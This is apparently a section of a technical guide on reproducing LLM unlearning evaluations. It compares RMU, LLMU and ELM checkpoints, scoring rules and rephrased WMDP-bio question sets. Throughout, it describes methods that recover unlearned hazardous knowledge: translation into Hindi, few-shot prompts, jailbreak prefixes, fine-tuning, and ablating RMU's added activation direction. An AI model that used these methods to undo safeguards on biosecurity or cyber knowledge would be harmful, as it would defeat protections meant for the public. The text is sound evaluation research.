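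## Matching the unlearned model and how strongly it was unlearned

Both teams tested the same copy of Zephyr RMU, so a difference between models cannot explain why their Hindi results differ. It could explain a disagreement about most other models in the reference paper, because RMU and LLMU are training procedures with adjustable settings. Two teams can apply RMU to the same base model and end up with one model that has hardly changed and another that can no longer write a sentence.

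### The two objectives and their settings

RMU adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of two losses, averaged over many texts:

RMU loss = ‖a′(forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖a′(retain) − a(retain)‖²

- a(retain) stands for the original model's activations at one chosen layer, ℓ, when it reads a text from the retain set.
- a′(forget) and a′(retain) are the activations at the same layer in the model under training, for texts from the forget set and the retain set.
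- u is a random vector of length 1. The program draws it once before training and then keeps it fixed.
- c is the scale, the number that multiplies u.
- α is the retain weight, which sets how much the second loss counts.
- The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences.

The forget loss pushes the activations on unwanted text towards an unrelated point, and the retain loss keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. A larger c puts that point further away. A smaller α lets the model's other abilities change more, and more training steps or a higher learning rate move the weights further. The layer determines where in the network the disruption begins. The layer number can cause confusion, because the public RMU code uses 7 for the output of layer 7, which is also the input to layer 8.

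The retain weight, α, matters most for text that resembles both the forget and retain sets, such as harmless biology. If a forget text and a retain text always produce the same activations, the loss is smallest when those activations are a′ = (c·u + α·a) / (1 + α). They move halfway from their original values, a, to the random target, c·u, when α = 1, but only a tenth of the way when α = 9.

For LLMU, Doshi and Stickland most likely used this form, without the random-answer loss:

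LLMU loss = ε₁ × L_fgt + ε₃ × L_nor

L_fgt is the average log-probability the model assigns to each next token of the forget text, so reducing it makes the text less likely. L_nor is the KL divergence on the retain set, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weights ε₁ and ε₃ set the balance between the two.

LLMU's forget loss, L_fgt, has no lowest value, whereas RMU's cannot go below zero. Each tenfold cut in a token's probability, such as from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, lowers its log-probability by 2.3. Training can therefore keep lowering L_fgt long after the model has stopped producing the text, and only the retain loss and the end of training limit the damage. As a result, how strongly LLMU unlearns is especially sensitive to ε₁ and the number of steps.

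The damage shows in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. On general web pages, Doshi and Stickland measured a perplexity of 7.9 for the original Zephyr and 8.5 for the public RMU checkpoint. Their Zephyr model unlearned on WMDP with LLMU scored about 30,000. Their Llama LLMU model scored only 25.7, compared with 13.6 for the original Llama, although they selected both LLMU models by the same rule.

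### How the reference paper chose its checkpoints

Doshi and Stickland trained each RMU model for 1,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50. They trained each LLMU model for 5,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500. For RMU, they tuned c, α and the layer. For LLMU, they tuned ε₁, fixed ε₃ at 1, and used LoRA to save memory.

They evaluated checkpoints until one met three conditions: raw accuracy below 20% on the unlearning benchmark, MMLU accuracy above 50%, and a score above 5 on MT-Bench, which grades chat answers out of 10. Each combination of dataset, method and model took roughly ten runs. The public Zephyr RMU checkpoint did not come from this search.

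Because the search stopped at the first checkpoint that passed, the accepted models differ considerably in how strongly they were unlearned. Llama LLMU barely passed on general ability, with 51.2% on MMLU and 5.17 on MT-Bench, down from 65.1% and 8.07 before unlearning. Its raw accuracy on WMDP-bio was 3.0%, whereas Zephyr LLMU passed with 18.5%. Doshi and Stickland note that saving checkpoints more often might have changed the results. The paper also doesn't give the final values of c, α, ℓ and ε₁, so a team working only from the paper would have to repeat the search and would probably end up with a different model.

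### A limit below chance

The 20% limit is below the 25% expected from guessing, so a model that has lost all the relevant knowledge but still answers every question fails the rule.

Raw accuracy is coverage times accuracy when answered, so a model can pass by leaving enough questions unanswered. A model that only guesses will pass if it answers fewer than 80% of the questions. The original Llama was right on 71% of WMDP-bio. A version that kept all that knowledge could also pass if it answered fewer than 28% of the questions and those were no easier for it than the rest. Under this rule, models that stop answering therefore pass more easily, whatever they know, and almost any prompt that gets such a model to answer again will raise its raw accuracy.

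Doshi and Stickland published enough to separate the two effects. In this table, each arrow leads from the unmodified questions to the most effective test:

| Llama model and task | Raw accuracy | Coverage (calculated) | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, WMDP-bio | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% |
| RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | 6.0% → 16.4% | 18% → 60% | 33.6% → 27.4% |
| RMU, Wikipedia biology | 13.6% → 37.6% | 40% → 89% | 34.2% → 42.4% |
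| LLMU, Wikipedia biology | 11.7% → 39.6% | 20% → 62% | 57.2% → 64.3% |

Adding five solved elementary mathematics questions to the prompt doubled Llama RMU's raw accuracy on WMDP-bio, but almost all of the increase came from coverage. On the cybersecurity questions, raw accuracy nearly tripled even though the answers themselves became less accurate. These increases are therefore poor evidence that the prompts restored knowledge.

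In the Wikipedia results, by contrast, both models answered at least twice as many questions and were also right more often when they answered. Guesses on the additional questions would have lowered that accuracy, so the prompts must have given access to some real knowledge. The selection rule exaggerates the increases but doesn't explain all of them.

To avoid favoring checkpoints that don't answer, a team could set the target at chance instead of below it. For example, it could choose the checkpoint whose logit accuracy is closest to 25% and set minimums for both coverage and MMLU.

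### Three Llama models with one name

Each team also tested a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model labeled RMU, but the two models were different checkpoints. Doshi and Stickland trained theirs on alternating biology and cybersecurity texts and selected it with the rule above. The reproducing team took its model from *LLM GAT*, a public collection of 64 unlearned models on Hugging Face, with eight evenly spaced checkpoints for each of eight methods.

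*LLM GAT* reported results for each method's checkpoint with the highest "unlearning score", which measures how much further a model's WMDP-bio ability has fallen than its general ability. General ability was measured with MMLU, MT-Bench and AGIEval. This is closer to a fair matching rule than a fixed 20% limit, because a model that is damaged equally at everything does not get a high score. However, the reproducing paper's tables label every model from the collection "checkpoint-8", which is presumably the last one saved. If an earlier checkpoint scored higher, the reproducing team tested a more strongly unlearned model than the one *LLM GAT* reported.

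In 2026 another researcher tested a third Llama RMU checkpoint, also public. The published figures for the three are hard to compare:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct RMU model | WMDP-bio, unmodified questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference paper | 10.8% raw accuracy | Above 50% on MMLU, by the selection rule |
| Reproducing paper, from *LLM GAT* | 27.3% logit accuracy | 53.3% on tinyMMLU |
| 2026 test | 28.0% logit accuracy | 62.5% on MMLU |

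The reproducing team's model had a logit accuracy between 25.1% and 29.9% on every rewording, so those prompts recovered nothing measurable. The reference paper's increase to 21.3% was measured with different weights and different scoring, so the two results do not contradict each other. The reproducing paper also has a table for a "Llama3-8B-RMU" with slightly different scores, but its list of models does not make clear which checkpoint that was.

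TinyMMLU is a selection of 100 MMLU questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. It can detect a ruined model but is too imprecise to match two usable ones.

The same problem affects other methods, such as GradDiff, which trains against the forget set while training normally on the retain set. The GradDiff version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the reproducing paper scored 45.6% on tinyMMLU, while the one in the 2026 test scored 24.9% on MMLU, which is chance level. Their logit accuracies on WMDP-bio were almost equal, at 27.4% and 26.4%. A team that matched the two on forgetting alone would have compared a model that had lost some of its general ability with one that had lost nearly all of it.

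Model availability probably determined which comparisons the reproducing team could make. The Zephyr RMU checkpoint and the ELM and *LLM GAT* models were public, but the team had to request the LLMU models. The published paper contains no LLMU results, so it does not test the largest increases in the reference paper.

### Evidence that strength changes the verdict

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of unlearning by changing the learning rate and the number of unlearning requests, each request being another batch of data to remove. In their simpler task, they unlearned computer code and abstracts of scientific papers from Yi-6B, an open language model. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on the forget set and measured how much accuracy came back.

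The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. These are scores on running text and code, so the 25% line does not apply. The first four rows show gradient ascent, the forget loss of LLMU with no retain loss to hold it back. The last three show RMU on the same kind of task:

| Method and learning rate | Requests | Forget set after unlearning | Retain set after unlearning | Forget set after fine-tuning |
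|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 3×10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% |
| Gradient ascent, 5×10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 3×10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3% | 36.1% | 70.5% |
| Gradient ascent, 3×10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| RMU, 3×10⁻⁶ | Several | 48.9% | 58.6% | 79.8% |
| RMU, 5×10⁻⁶ | Several | 22.1% | 38.5% | 78.5% |
| RMU, 3×10⁻⁵ | Several | 2.3% | 5.1% | 45.5% |

With 100 requests, models unlearned with gradient ascent went from full recovery to almost none when the learning rate was raised sixfold. At the higher learning rate, changing the number of requests had a similar effect. The pattern across the three learning rates held over four random seeds, each with the requests in a different order. A team that tested only one of these settings could therefore accurately report either that gradient ascent hides knowledge or that it destroys it. Models unlearned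 with RMU also recovered less at the highest rate, though they still regained a good deal.

Fine-tuning on the forget set can teach the model the material again, so a high score afterwards doesn't prove that the model had kept any of it. Xu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned on unrelated data. Their gradient-ascent model, with a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁶ and 100 requests, scored 0.0% on the forget set. Fine-tuning it on unrelated data equal in amount to the forget set brought the score back to 65.7%, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

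Paraphrases, a jailbreak prefix and five examples from the forget set all left the same model's accuracy at 0.03% or less. As with the public Zephyr RMU checkpoint, prompts and fine-tuning lead to opposite conclusions. But Xu and colleagues tried these prompts at only one setting, so their results do not show whether prompts work better on weakly unlearned models. Nearby weaker settings had already destroyed most of the abilities the model was meant to retain, so a minimum MMLU score would probably have excluded this setting too.

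Accuracy cannot measure how strongly a model was unlearned once the model has collapsed. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates, and all three resulting models scored between 0.0% and 0.2% on both sets. After fine-tuning, two of them returned to 73.2% and 77.2% on the forget set, while the third stayed at 0.2%. Matching on accuracy before fine-tuning would therefore have treated the three models as equally unlearned.

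They propose a measure that can distinguish such models without fine-tuning. It is the distance that the average activations at each layer have moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most, averaged over all layers. The distances for the three Llama models are 1.8, 2.6 and 33.9, and the model that did not recover has the largest.

However, the scale of the distance differs between methods. NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only 1.3, less than any of the gradient-ascent models moved, but the NPO model recovered to just 43.6%. The distance may help match two checkpoints from the same method and base model, but not an RMU model with an LLMU model.

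Some figures in the paper need checking before anyone reuses them. For a method that trains on random labels, the forget accuracy after six requests is 72.7% in one table and 0.4% in another, though the setting is the same. The gradient-ascent results above are consistent across tables.

### One RMU result on two base models

A 2024 experiment shows how difficult it is to apply a finding about one RMU model to another. Two researchers spent a few days examining the public Zephyr RMU checkpoint. They ran hazardous prompts through the original and unlearned models and used the difference in average activations to estimate the random direction that RMU adds. They calculated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then removed both from the unlearned model's activations at every layer while it ran.

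The model became mostly coherent on hazardous topics again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-bio and about 45% of what it had lost on the cybersecurity questions. The two researchers concluded that RMU works partly by flooding the activations with noise, which is easy to remove, and partly through some deeper change.

The 2026 test applied the same technique to six public checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each from a different unlearning method. It also fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-bio. The figures for WMDP-bio are logit accuracies, and the starting values differed by up to 0.3 points between the two experiments:

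| Method | WMDP-bio before | Direction removed | After fine-tuning on mathematics | MMLU before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | No confirmed recovery | 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
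| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed recovery | 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |

The finding carried over to Llama RMU, but removing the direction recovered 57% of the lost accuracy instead of 71%. Removing random directions or a matched control direction had no such effect. One checkpoint per base model is not enough to tell whether the difference between 57% and 71% comes from the base model, the strength of the unlearning, or small changes in the technique.

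Fine-tuning on mathematics recovered about 92% of what Llama RMU had lost. This checkpoint's weights therefore still contained most of the knowledge that removing the direction had not recovered.

The other rows need more caution. GradDiff started at chance on MMLU and gained 30 points, so its higher WMDP-bio score may only mean that the model had regained some general ability. Removing a direction raised NPO's score by 30 points, but the model produced incoherent text on every subject. That score is also the best of 16 variants of the technique, which inflates it somewhat.

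In a small sample of written answers from RMU and ILU-RMU that had changed after the intervention, only 40% to 47% contained reasoning that supported the chosen option, which is a similar reason for caution. Among answers that were correct throughout, 60% to 63% did, so the unlearned models reasoned poorly even without the intervention.

### Matching in practice

The best match is the identical model file. The team should record its version and checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), then run the original questions before rewording them. If the weights are not public, the team should ask for them in the first week.

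A team that has to train its own model should match the reference model on both forgetting and retained ability. To compare forgetting, the team needs both logit accuracy and coverage on the benchmark. Differences of two or three points on WMDP-bio are within sampling error. To compare retained ability, the team should use the full MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, and read some of the model's ordinary answers. If the team can't calculate coverage from the reference paper's figures, it should state that it could not match the models on coverage.

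Two models can match on all of these scores and still differ in how easily the unlearned knowledge comes back. Briefly fine-tuning both on the same unrelated text, for the same number of steps, can reveal the difference. This requires both sets of weights or a published fine-tuning result for the reference model.

Matching a single checkpoint is still unreliable because checkpoints vary so much between runs. It is better to save checkpoints throughout training, choose about five that range from barely changed to badly damaged, and run every rewording on each. One plot can then show retained ability on one axis and accuracy under each rewording on the other. If the reference paper's number falls within the range of these results, unlearning strength alone could explain the discrepancy. If no checkpoint comes near it, the scoring or the questions are more likely to be the cause.

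## Matching how answers are scored

Two teams testing identical weights can publish very different accuracies if they use different rules for scoring answers that aren't one of the four letters. The rule hardly matters for a model that answers nearly every question, but the public Zephyr RMU checkpoint gives no letter for 63% of the unmodified WMDP-bio questions, so its score depends mostly on the rule.

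### Four accuracies from one run

Jang and colleagues' published figures for this checkpoint correspond to 470 of 1,273 questions answered, 182 of them correctly. The letter with the highest logit was correct on 385 questions.

These counts give the raw accuracy, accuracy when answered and logit accuracy. One of the paper's figures uses a fourth rule, chance credit, which counts each unreadable answer as 25% correct, the value of a random guess:

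score with chance credit = raw accuracy + (1 − coverage) × 0.25

For the RMU checkpoint, this is 0.143 + 0.631 × 0.25 = 0.301. The table compares it with Zephyr ELM on questions that follow Hindi filler text:

| Measure | RMU, unmodified questions | ELM, Hindi filler text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 36.9% | 98.7% |
| Raw accuracy | 14.3% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy when answered | 38.7% | 58.0% |
| Score with chance credit (calculated) | 30.1% | 57.6% |
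| Logit accuracy | 30.2% | 57.1% |

ELM's four scores are within a point of each other because the model answered almost every question. RMU's four scores span 24 points.

Chance credit and logit accuracy agree for RMU because they treat the 803 unanswered questions almost alike. Chance credit assumes that 25% of them are right, and the highest-scoring letter was in fact right on 25.2%. In general:

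logit accuracy − score with chance credit = (1 − coverage) × (logit accuracy on unanswered questions − 0.25)

A large positive difference would suggest that the model ranks the correct letter first on questions it doesn't answer. In the RMU table, the difference is at most about 1.3 points for any rewording.

Jang and colleagues switch between these rules. Their detailed tables for Zephyr RMU and ELM give every measure except chance credit, but the bar chart comparing the two methods uses chance credit. For most other models they report only logit accuracies, and in another figure they shift the scale so that 25% becomes zero. Doshi and Stickland calculate all their increases from raw accuracy, list accuracy when answered separately in its own column, and publish no logit accuracies.

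*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 29% on WMDP-bio for Zephyr unlearned with RMU and treats 25% as the score for random answers, which only makes sense if every question gets an answer. A reader who compared this 29% with the reference paper's 14.6% could wrongly conclude that one RMU model had forgotten twice as much as the other.

### The tenfold increase, rescored

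On WMDP-bio, the more than tenfold increase is Llama LLMU's rise from 3.0% on the original wording to 37.4% in Hindi, an increase of 1,150%. These percentages are consistent with 38 correct out of 64 questions answered on the original wording and 476 out of 980 in Hindi. On those counts, coverage rose about 15-fold and accuracy on answered questions fell by about a fifth, which together give the published 12.5-fold increase.

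Chance credit changes the picture for all four WMDP-bio models. Each arrow leads from the unmodified questions to the test with the highest raw accuracy:

| Model and test | Coverage (calculated) | Raw accuracy | Accuracy when answered | Chance credit (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama LLMU, Hindi | 5% → 77% | 3.0% → 37.4% | 59.4% → 48.6% | 26.7% → 43.1% |
| Llama RMU, five solved questions | 36% → 70% | 10.8% → 21.3% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 26.7% → 28.8% |
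| Zephyr RMU, Hindi | 37% → 91% | 14.6% → 29.3% | 39.1% → 32.1% | 30.3% → 31.5% |
| Zephyr LLMU, Bengali | 27% → 76% | 18.5% → 25.4% | 68.9% → 33.3% | 36.8% → 31.3% |

Only Llama LLMU still shows a clear increase. The two RMU models gain one or two points, which sampling error could explain. Zephyr LLMU loses more than five points on the test the paper lists as most effective against it.

There is a good case for raw accuracy. Llama LLMU gave 438 more correct answers when the questions were in Hindi than when they used the original wording. It gave 916 more answers in total, and guessing would have made only about 229 of those correct, so the Hindi questions did draw on real knowledge. But wrong answers also rose from 26 to 504, and a user would have nothing to tell them apart from the correct ones.

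The argument for chance credit applies only to multiple-choice tests, where a user can guess whenever the model gives no letter and expect to score 26.7% on the original questions. Outside such a test, the user has no set of four answers to guess from, so an unreadable reply is useless.

Neither rule measures how much knowledge the translation recovered, which depends on how the model ranked the letters on the 1,209 questions it originally left unanswered. The reference paper has no logits for those questions. If the correct letter already had the highest score on nearly half of them, the translation only made existing knowledge readable. Giving chance credit means assuming that the model knew none of the answers.

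Ratios make the problem worse when the starting score is close to zero. Ten more correct answers out of 1,273 on the original wording would have brought the increase below tenfold. Subtracting chance doesn't help, since Llama LLMU's score with chance credit still rises more than tenfold, from 1.7 to 18.1 points above 25%.

The share of lost accuracy that was recovered is a more stable summary. The original Llama scored 71.0%. With chance credit, unlearning lowered that by 44.3 points, and the Hindi questions restored 16.4 of them, or 37%. On the cybersecurity questions, where raw accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, the share is also about 37%.

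The scoring rule can also change which test counts as the best. Version 2 of the reference paper listed a different best test for each of the two Zephyr models, and with chance credit both of those tests score higher than the ones that replaced them. Zephyr LLMU scores 37.9% with technical terms removed and 31.3% in Bengali. Zephyr RMU scores 32.8% with five solved law questions in the prompt and 31.5% in Hindi. Taking the highest raw accuracy tends to pick prompts that make a model answer more often, just as selecting checkpoints by raw accuracy tends to pick models that don't answer.

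This does not overturn the reference paper's broader claim. Prompts did recover knowledge on the task of unlearning Wikipedia's biology articles, where three of the four models still gain roughly 10 to 18 points with chance credit.

Chance credit does narrow the gap in the failed reproduction. In raw accuracy, the two teams' results for Zephyr RMU in Hindi are 12 to 13 points apart. With chance credit, the reference paper's score is 31.5% and the reproducing paper's are 28.2% and 29.7%, a gap of two or three points. The teams' results therefore differ mainly in how often this checkpoint answers in Hindi, and very little in how much knowledge it shows. Under this rule, Doshi and Stickland would have found almost no recovery either.

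### What counts as an answer

Most evaluations are meant to show what a model can do, so marking an unreadable answer as wrong is cautious. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of how to choose between language models for a given question, does this and calls it the conservative choice. In an unlearning test, the same rule favors the unlearning method, because unreadable answers lower the score and a lower score counts as success.

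Whether a missing answer should count as success depends on the aim of the unlearning. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, want their unlearned model to refuse, so they count its refusal rate of over 90% as a success. They also report that the model was as uncertain about the options as if it were choosing at random. Publishing both figures lets readers tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to.

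The evaluator also needs a rule for recognising an answer. Jang and colleagues look only at the next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which first-token scoring fails. A model may begin with "I believe the answer is" and give the letter later, or begin with "A" as an article, as in "A possible answer could be C".

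More elaborate rules can also record the wrong letter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the first non-empty line as the answer if it is a valid letter. Otherwise it searches upwards from the last line for a valid letter standing alone, and uses the first character if it finds none. On a four-option test, this rule correctly reads "I believe the answer is A" as A. On a ten-option test, where I is also a valid letter, it would record I.

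*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) avoids these problems by letting the model write a full answer and having a second language model extract the final choice. The second model is instructed not to solve the question itself, and it can report that there is no clear answer or that there are several. The paper publishes the share of clear answers as the "Valid Answer Rate", which is equivalent to coverage. This method would probably raise the coverage of a model that answers in sentences, but a reproducing team must also match the second model's version and instructions.

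At temperature 0, a model always produces its most likely token, so reading the output and comparing the answer letters' probabilities give identical results only if that token is one of the letters. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, says the two methods give identical results at temperature 0, but Zephyr RMU's most likely token is not one of the letters on 803 of the 1,273 questions. On the other 470, the two methods should agree exactly, and they nearly do, with 182 and 183 correct answers.

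Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space before it, so a parser that accepts only one of them will mark some valid answers as unreadable. A space after "Answer:" at the end of the prompt can change which one the model produces. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also reviews earlier work which found that models favour certain letters and that the order of the options affects accuracy. The prompt template should therefore be reported with the scoring rule, including details such as Doshi and Stickland's removal of the subject name and the start-of-text marker in Qi and colleagues' tests.

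Evaluation software sets many of these details by default, and the defaults can change between releases. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) cites the exact commit of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used evaluation program. Jang and colleagues cite a July 2024 release of the same program and write that they "partly use" it, so it is unclear which results came from their own code.

The best protection against scoring differences is to save enough from each run to apply another paper's scoring rule later without running the model again. For every question, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* stores the prompt as text and as tokens, the raw output, the parsed answer, the correct answer, the log-probabilities of the answer letters and whether parsing succeeded.

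### Checking published tables

In the reproducing paper's table for Zephyr ELM, the row for the unmodified questions reports a raw accuracy of 18.3%, but multiplying its coverage by its accuracy when answered gives 28.6%. The row's other cells match the Vietnamese row. Converting the percentages into whole questions helps to locate the error. The 18.3% fits 233 correct answers out of 1,273. The other cells don't fit 1,273 questions, but they do fit 1,173, with 1,103 answered and 336 correct. The Vietnamese row in the RMU table also fits 1,173 questions. Most likely, the Vietnamese file was 100 questions short and its results ended up in the wrong row. By the same method, the French translation seems to have 1,263 questions and the poems 1,269.

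The 18.3% may therefore be a genuine result. If the model was right on about 30% of the questions it answered, its coverage would have been about 61%, close to the 66.5% in the same table for questions without technical terms, which are also in English. With chance credit, the score would be about 28%, against 30% if the copied cells were correct. Hindi filler raises the score to 57.6%, well above either starting value, so the error makes little difference to the main finding about ELM. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ELM, claims that ELM models perform near chance on the erased subjects, and both starting values roughly fit that claim.

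A second inconsistency is harder to explain. Two of the paper's tables give logit accuracies for what appears to be the same ELM checkpoint:

| Questions | Detailed ELM table | Logit-only table |
|---|---|---|
| English filler text | 39.8% | 35.2% |
| Hindi filler text | 57.1% | 55.1% |
| Poem | 32.6% | 28.7% |
| Terms replaced with variables | 28.8% | 32.5% |
| Farsi translation | 32.8% | 36.2% |

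The differences go in both directions, so a single shift in scoring doesn't explain them. The gap for English filler is 58 questions. Both tables give 30.2% for the unmodified questions, but the first table's figure is one of the copied cells, so the match isn't evidence that the scoring was the same.

The tinyMMLU scores are evidence that different programs produced the two kinds of table. tinyMMLU has 100 questions, so an ordinary accuracy must be a whole percentage. The detailed table gives 62% for RMU, but the logit-only table gives 60.82%, which must come from another formula, probably one that estimates the score on the full MMLU. If the programs did differ, different prompt templates or newly generated rephrasings could explain the gaps in the ELM results. The paper gives no reason for the gaps, and it has an anonymous-review placeholder where the link to the code should be. The cause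 will remain unknown until somebody compares the code and saved outputs behind both tables. Jang and colleagues posted the paper on 11 June 2025 and revised it on 14 August, so a question to them about these tables should state which version it refers to.

The check can fail even when there is no error, because the identity holds for pooled questions but not for averages across subjects. Suppose a model answers every question in one subject and gets 40% right, then answers 20% of the questions in another and gets 80% of those right. Its average raw accuracy is 28%, but its average coverage (60%) times its average accuracy when answered (60%) is 36%. Doshi and Stickland average over ten MMLU subjects in the Wikipedia task, so coverage calculated from those figures is approximate.

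### When automatic scores disagree with readers

Free-text answers avoid the problem of missing letters but create others. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a small Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget facts about invented authors. TOFU's standard scores include the probability of the original answer and ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Low values on both are supposed to indicate forgetting.

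One model, unlearned with gradient ascent, answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always" and scored 0.00 on every measure, the best possible score. Another, unlearned with NPO, was supposed to forget that an author writes in English but still replied that she mainly writes in English. The probability of the original answer had nevertheless fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20, because the model had changed the sentence around the fact.

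To catch both failures, Li, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 5 for naturalness and for how much its meaning differed from the original. NPO's answers stayed considerably closer in meaning to the original than those of a model trained without the forgotten data, so the English example was part of a wider pattern.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compared ROUGE-L and a language-model judge with human judgments on 360 queries. The judge matched the human judgments almost perfectly, while ROUGE-L matched them poorly. Switching between the two changed the ranking of unlearning methods on RWKU, a benchmark about real people.

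Language model judges only approximate human scoring. In *MLUBench* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, GPT-4o and two doctoral students scored the same results. Most of the ten scores were close, but the largest gap was seven points, and in one case GPT-4o gave 7% where the students gave 1%. As with the tenfold increase, the ratio between such small scores means very little. *GRACE* (2026) compared three language models as judges and found strong agreement on five of six criteria. A team reproducing a result should therefore keep the judge and its instructions fixed, and have people check a sample.

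Researchers must also choose how to combine scores across rewordings of a question. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) takes the worst result among several paraphrases of each question the model should have forgotten. The researchers whose protocol it adapts had defined this score as an average, but did not use it in their own evaluation. Taking the worst result suits free-text answers, which a model rarely gets right by luck, but would be badly misleading on a four-option test. A model that guessed independently on ten rewordings of each question would get at least one right for 94% of the questions, so it would seem to have forgotten almost nothing.

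## Matching the rephrased and translated questions

Both teams took the original WMDP-bio questions from the public benchmark, but each made its own Hindi translation. Zephyr RMU answered about 91% of the reference paper's Hindi questions and about 51% of the reproducing paper's, so the difference in translations is the obvious possible cause to check.

### How a rephrased question set is made

A script inserts each benchmark question into a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate the text into Hindi, and sends it to a generator model. The script then cleans up the output, adds the four answer options and stores the result with the original answer key. Scores on these questions are valid only if the answer key is still correct for the new wording.

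A harmless example shows how that can fail. Suppose the question is "What do ribosomes produce?", with the options proteins, fats, sugars and DNA, and the instruction is to reword it without technical terms:

| Version | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | What is it that ribosomes make? | Tests the same fact, but keeps the technical term |
| Needed term lost | What do the tiny structures inside cells produce? | More than one option is defensible |
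| Answer given away | What do a cell's protein factories produce? | A reader who knows no biology can answer |

The only faithful version ignores the instruction. The other two obey it, and a generator model could easily write either.

Terms lost in rephrasing or translation lower the score of every model, including the original one, while added clues that reveal the answer raise it. If 10% of the questions reveal the answer, a model that guesses on the rest will score 32.5% instead of 25%. Zephyr RMU had about the same accuracy on the Hindi questions it answered in the reference paper, although a translation is less likely than a simplification to add such clues.

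The generator's temperature, which controls how random its output is, also affects reproducibility. At temperature 1, a model writes a different poem each time, so another team can't recreate a lost set of poems even with the same model and instruction. Translations made at temperature 0 are easier to repeat, but hosted models don't always return identical text for identical requests.

A generator with safety training may also refuse to translate some WMDP-bio questions, since many touch on dangerous subjects, and respond with an apology instead. If the script doesn't catch this, it will save the apology as the question. Jang and colleagues told their generator to return the original text when it could not translate something. This makes apologies less likely but can leave English questions in a file labelled Hindi.

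Leftover English could explain the low coverage in Hindi only if it made up about three-quarters of the file. With coverage of 37% in English and 91% in Hindi, a mixture would need that share of English to reach 51%. Anyone opening the file would notice that much English immediately.

### What each team disclosed

| Detail | Reference paper | Reproducing paper |
|---|---|---|
| Generator model | Not named in the text | claude-3-5-haiku-20241022 |
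| Instructions | In the code only | Printed in the appendix |
| Temperature | Not in the text | 0 for translations and variables, 0.5 for conversations, 1 for poems and simplified wording |
| Filler passages | Described but not printed | Printed in the appendix |
| Parts translated | Questions and answers | Questions, according to the description |
| Quality check by a human reader | None reported | None reported |

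The only evidence here that the reference paper's generator was Claude Opus comes from the SPAR notes, and the entries that mention Opus give no version. Companies release several models under a name like Opus and later withdraw the older ones. The reproducing paper identifies its model with a dated identifier, but that model can still be withdrawn. A team should check the provider's list of retired models before planning to regenerate a set.

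### Rewordings that change less, or more, than their names suggest

One rewording replaces technical terms with variables. Both papers define the variables before the question, so the technical terms are still in the prompt. The ribosome example might become "X = ribosomes. What do X produce?" The reproducing paper's instruction also allows the generator to use no variables, so some questions may not have changed. If this rewording recovers nothing, that is little evidence of how a model responds when the technical terms are absent.

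Rewriting a question as a poem can unintentionally remove information. Doshi and Stickland give an example based on a question about which structures should be visible on a dental panoramic radiograph, an X-ray image of the whole jaw. The poem mentions a panoramic view, shadows and a ray, but omits the word "radiograph". A model that fails to link these words to an X-ray could get the question wrong even if it has the necessary anatomical knowledge.

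Models seem less likely to answer with a letter when a question is rephrased as a conversation. Zephyr RMU had its lowest coverage on the conversations, and Zephyr ELM gave a letter for 85.8% of them, compared with 98.4% of the poems. The example dialogue that the reproducing team gave its generator ends with one speaker asking the question, so a model may continue the dialogue instead of choosing a letter. RMU's raw accuracy of 9.4% on these questions therefore reflects the answer format at least as much as the model's knowledge of biology.

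### The filler passages

Adding filler text is the easiest rewording to repeat, because the question stays the same. Jang and colleagues describe their filler as randomly generated but print one passage each in English, Latin and Hindi. If the same Hindi passage preceded every question, another team can rerun the test that raised ELM to 57.3% without generating new filler. That team should take the passage from the code if possible, because copying Hindi script from a PDF can damage the characters.

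The printed passages differ in content as well as language. The English one is ten unrelated, whimsical sentences about cats, forests and stars, and the Latin one is ten lines of the standard "lorem ipsum" text. The Hindi one is connected prose about placeholder text, explaining that designers can use it in a layout and should replace it later. It opens with a greeting and ends with good wishes, rather like a chatbot's reply.

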